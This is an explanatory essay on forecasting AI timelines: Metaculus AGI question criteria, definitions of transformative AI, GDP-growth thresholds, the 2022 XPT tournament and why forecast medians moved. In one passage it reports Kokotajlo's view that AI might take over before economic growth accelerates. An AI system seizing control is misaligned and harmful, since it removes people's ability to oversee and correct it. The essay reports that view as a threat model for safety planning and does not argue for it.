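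The first two descriptions are partly about abilities, so the distinction between effects and tests isn't exact, but they are abilities to do whole jobs. Karnofsky also wanted the term to cover AI that is much less general than a person. A system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up technological progress enough, yet still fail the Metaculus tests.

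Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, says that most people misunderstand the definition and tend to imagine a much smaller change, perhaps because of talk about a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment, and the first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the idea of transformative AI more measurable in her 2020 work on AI timelines. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes her definition: software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so this means growth of roughly 30% a year, which would double the economy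 in under three years instead of about 23.

Forecasting questions turn this into a threshold for measured growth, usually 15%, 25% or 30% in a single year. That is stricter than Cotra's definition. A powerful AI system that governments banned could still be transformative in her sense, because her definition assumes that everyone who could profit from the system uses it. But the growth would never appear in the statistics, so a question about growth would stay open.

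In *AMA*, an online question session, Cotra (2021) said that whether Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI in 2032 or 2050 would affect its priorities. In the same session, someone pointed out that a Metaculus definition of "fully general AI" was "considerably weaker" than Open Philanthropy's idea of transformative AI, and the person who had cited the definition admitted to not having read it carefully enough. That criticism was of the weak question and applies less strongly to the strong one, but passing the strong question's tests still wouldn't satisfy any of Karnofsky's descriptions.

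### Problems with measuring effects

The word "precipitates" in the definition of transformative AI is ambiguous. Suppose the AI of 2027 would transform the economy over twelve years if development stopped there, and the AI of 2028 would do it in two. The 2028 systems bring about the transition, but the 2027 systems were already capable of it, and the definition doesn't specify which of them counts as transformative. Some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform the world even without further progress, which on one reading of the definition implies that transformative AI is already here.

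Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) can also lag far behind AI's abilities. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. If so, very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich. GDP also depends on prices. One commenter imagined someone finding a way to make caviar cheaply and then inventing a car that runs on it. Measured at today's caviar price, output might grow enormously, though the world would look much the same.

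Kokotajlo's objection is more serious for safety planning. He argues that AI might take over before GDP accelerates at all, an opinion he describes as strong but "lightly held". If he is right, it will already be too late to prepare by the date forecast for 30% growth.

Energy use is a possible alternative, since people can measure it without using prices. In December 2024, Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* had a median of August 2082, with almost a quarter of the probability after 2200, based on only 39 forecasters. The measure probably makes Kokotajlo's problem worse, because new power stations take years to build and an AI could do enormous harm without them.

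### The 2022 tournament

How much the definition matters is clearest when the same people forecast both kinds of event. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came close to this. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 169 people took part over four months. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-range forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI or other large risks. They worked alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could earn rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

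One of the tournament's questions combined the conversation, knowledge and programming tests from Metaculus's strong question with the Atari game from its weak question. Hadshar places its difficulty between those two. 80,000 Hours says the tournament used the same definition as Metaculus, but the tournament's question left out the model car.

The superforecasters' median date for passing these tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median chance of only 3.8% that transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, would arrive by 2070. They gave 13% to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or cause an equally profound change. So they thought a system had about an even chance of passing the tests by 2060, but that explosive growth was very unlikely even by 2070.

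The exact figures are weak evidence. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters answered the question about the tests, compared with 78 who answered the later survey, although Hadshar reports the same 2060 median among those who did both. Survey respondents received no rewards and did not work in teams, and the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. Some answers were also inconsistent. Growth above 15% by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, yet the superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and only 3% by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 15% by 2070 and only 5% by 2100.

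Still, even five times 3.8% is below 20%, so errors of this kind are unlikely to close the gap. A better reason for doubt is that the superforecasters might be wrong about economics. METR notes that experts disagree about how much automated AI research would change the economy.

### Metaculus's own dates for transformative AI

Metaculus has separate questions about transformative AI and about growth. Longterm Wiki stored copies of them in February 2026, within a month of its copies of the weak and strong questions:

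| Question | Median | Date of copy | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | April 2028 | 20 March 2026 | about 1,700 |
| Strong question | September 2032 | 15 March 2026 | about 1,800 |
| Transformative AI | May 2040 | 26 February 2026 | 169 |
| World GDP 30% above its previous peak | October 2059 | 26 February 2026 | 114 |

Using the median for the strong AGI question as a date for transformative AI puts it almost eight years earlier than Metaculus's own forecast for transformative AI. The date for 30% growth is another 19 years after that.

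Another Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, implies a much earlier date for rapid economic growth. It covers the time between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% above every earlier year, and its median in July 2026 was 3.35 years. Adding that to the strong AGI question's median of September 2032, from Longterm Wiki's March copy, gives January 2036. The direct forecast for 30% growth is October 2059, nearly 24 years later. Combining medians from different months doesn't explain the gap, because using February's lag of 4.07 years would only move the sum to October 2036.

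The main mistake is to add medians. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 40 years away, and growth is equally likely to follow 1, 3 or 60 years after it. The medians are 6 and 3, which add up to 9. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include the 40 or the 60, so the median total is 41 years. A long delay at either stage makes the total long, and a median doesn't show how long the longest delays are.

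The Metaculus forecasts also have long tails, though less extreme ones. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the strong question would resolve after June 2041, and in February they gave the same chance to a lag of more than 16.4 years. Fitting curves to these forecasts and treating them as independent gives a rough combined median in the early or mid 2040s. This would explain about a third of the 24 years.

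Other differences must explain the rest. The thresholds are 25% and 30%, which matters little if growth is accelerating quickly but a lot if growth levels off between them. People may also see only "AGI" in a question's title and imagine something grander than passing four tests. The February forecast gave a one in four chance that the growth would come at least 1.24 years before AGI, which would be a very large false negative.

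The groups of forecasters are also small. Sixty-nine people had forecast the lag, and they may be more excited about AI than the 114 who had forecast 30% growth. Small groups also produce unstable medians. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of June 2037, and the date for 30% growth was October 2050. Seven months later, the first date had moved back by three years and the second by nine, while the forecast lag had hardly changed.

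The forecasts of growth after AGI don't fit together well either. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had a median of 9.45% in June 2025 and 7.41% in Metaculus' latest listing. Three years of 3% growth followed by two years of 25% would average about 11%, more than either median. If the question is about the fifth year alone, the disagreement with the lag forecast is much greater. A planner who wants a date for explosive growth should use the direct question, with its 114 forecasters, rather than derive one from other medians.

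### Whether forecasters answer the written question

All of this assumes that forecasters follow the criteria, but some critics suspect that many forecast their own idea of AGI instead. The strong question may not resolve for years, so careless forecasters won't soon see the effect on their scores.

Quoting the forecast dates is a problem whether or not forecasters follow the question's criteria. If they do, the median only estimates when an AI system will pass four tests. If they don't, objections to the model car test matter less, but nobody can say which idea of AGI the date refers to.

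Writers often overlook the difference between the criteria and transformative AI. A report on climate change said that Metaculus forecasters expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. A reader who thought forecasters gave a lot of weight to the exact criteria asked how the criteria supported that description. The author had assumed that this was what AGI meant, and asked whether to change the report. The technology site The Decoder likewise reported that Metaculus predicted "a weak human-like AI" in January 2026. The weak question was still open when that month ended, which is very little evidence about human-like AI. It is also little evidence against the forecasters, who gave the event an even chance of happening after their median date.

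### Why the dates moved later while AI sped up

The weak median has behaved oddly:

| Date of copy | Weak median | Time left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | December 2026 | 2 years | Anthony |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years | Anthony |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 2 years 1 month | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about a year | Metaculus |

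For about a year and a half, the forecast arrival of weakly general AI stayed two years away, while AI beat most people's expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so this isn't a systematic audit, but misses as large as the mathematics one are hard to attribute to selection.

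Part of the delay may occur simply because each month that a question stays open rules out some early dates. If forecasters always gave the weak question just under a 3% chance of resolving in the next month, their median would always be two years ahead. But that would mean AI's progress had not led them to expect the tests to be passed sooner.

They may have learned instead that the tests were a poor guide to progress, with a neglected Atari game delaying the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters who weren't bound by the Metaculus criteria also became more cautious in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford among those who moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and 2026. There was also less reason for surprise in 2025 than Todd's review might suggest. Epoch AI found that the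 median forecasts in one survey were close to the actual results on most of that year's benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the actual score was 40.7%.

According to FutureSearch, everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, while both Metaculus medians were slightly later in June than in March. This suggests that the difference came from the question criteria or from Metaculus members being slow to update. The Metaculus medians then moved sharply earlier, with the median for the strong AGI question going from February 2033 to November 2030.

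Relatively few people may have caused this. According to one older account of how Metaculus weights recent forecasts, the number of new forecasts needed for a substantial change is only about the square root of the number of forecasters, or about 44 for a question with 1,900 forecasters. A change in the median can therefore reflect who has submitted forecasts recently as well as what the whole group has learned.

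Todd also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. So forecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities but were roughly right about the economy. A planner shouldn't assume that because AI is passing tests early, faster growth will come early too.

### The case for using the dates anyway

Defenders of the Metaculus questions don't usually ask anyone to defer to the forecasts. One described them as rough averages of informed opinion, useful mainly for following how it changes. When Epoch AI combined several judgment-based forecasts of AI timelines, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Karnofsky or Cotra but less than it gave Samotsvety. The criteria are also fairly easy to check. An outsider can look up whether a model scored 90% on MMLU, but historians could take decades to agree whether a change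 was comparable to the industrial revolution.

A sceptic in the same discussion thought the forecasts were no better than coin flips. One commenter replied with a tally of Metaculus's Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community forecast averaged 0.254 a year before resolution, compared with 0.145 on questions of all kinds. However, the AI average covers only 13 questions, and Metaculus's own weighted forecast, which is separate from the community median, scored 0.107 on them. The tally doesn't directly test forecasts of dates several years away.

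The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI much closer to what planners care about. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The definition doesn't require a robot, and nobody could meet it by tuning a model for four tests.

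In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same chance and a date of 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date by which the experts gave a 50% chance to around 2057, based on their 75% chance of 2065 or earlier if it does happen. The median on the strong Metaculus question in June was February 2033. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but the forecasters are also different people, and nobody has asked both groups both questions.

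The panel's question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists, so panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress. The Metaculus tests mostly avoid this weakness. Answers to such questions are also easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after mishandling a similarly framed question.
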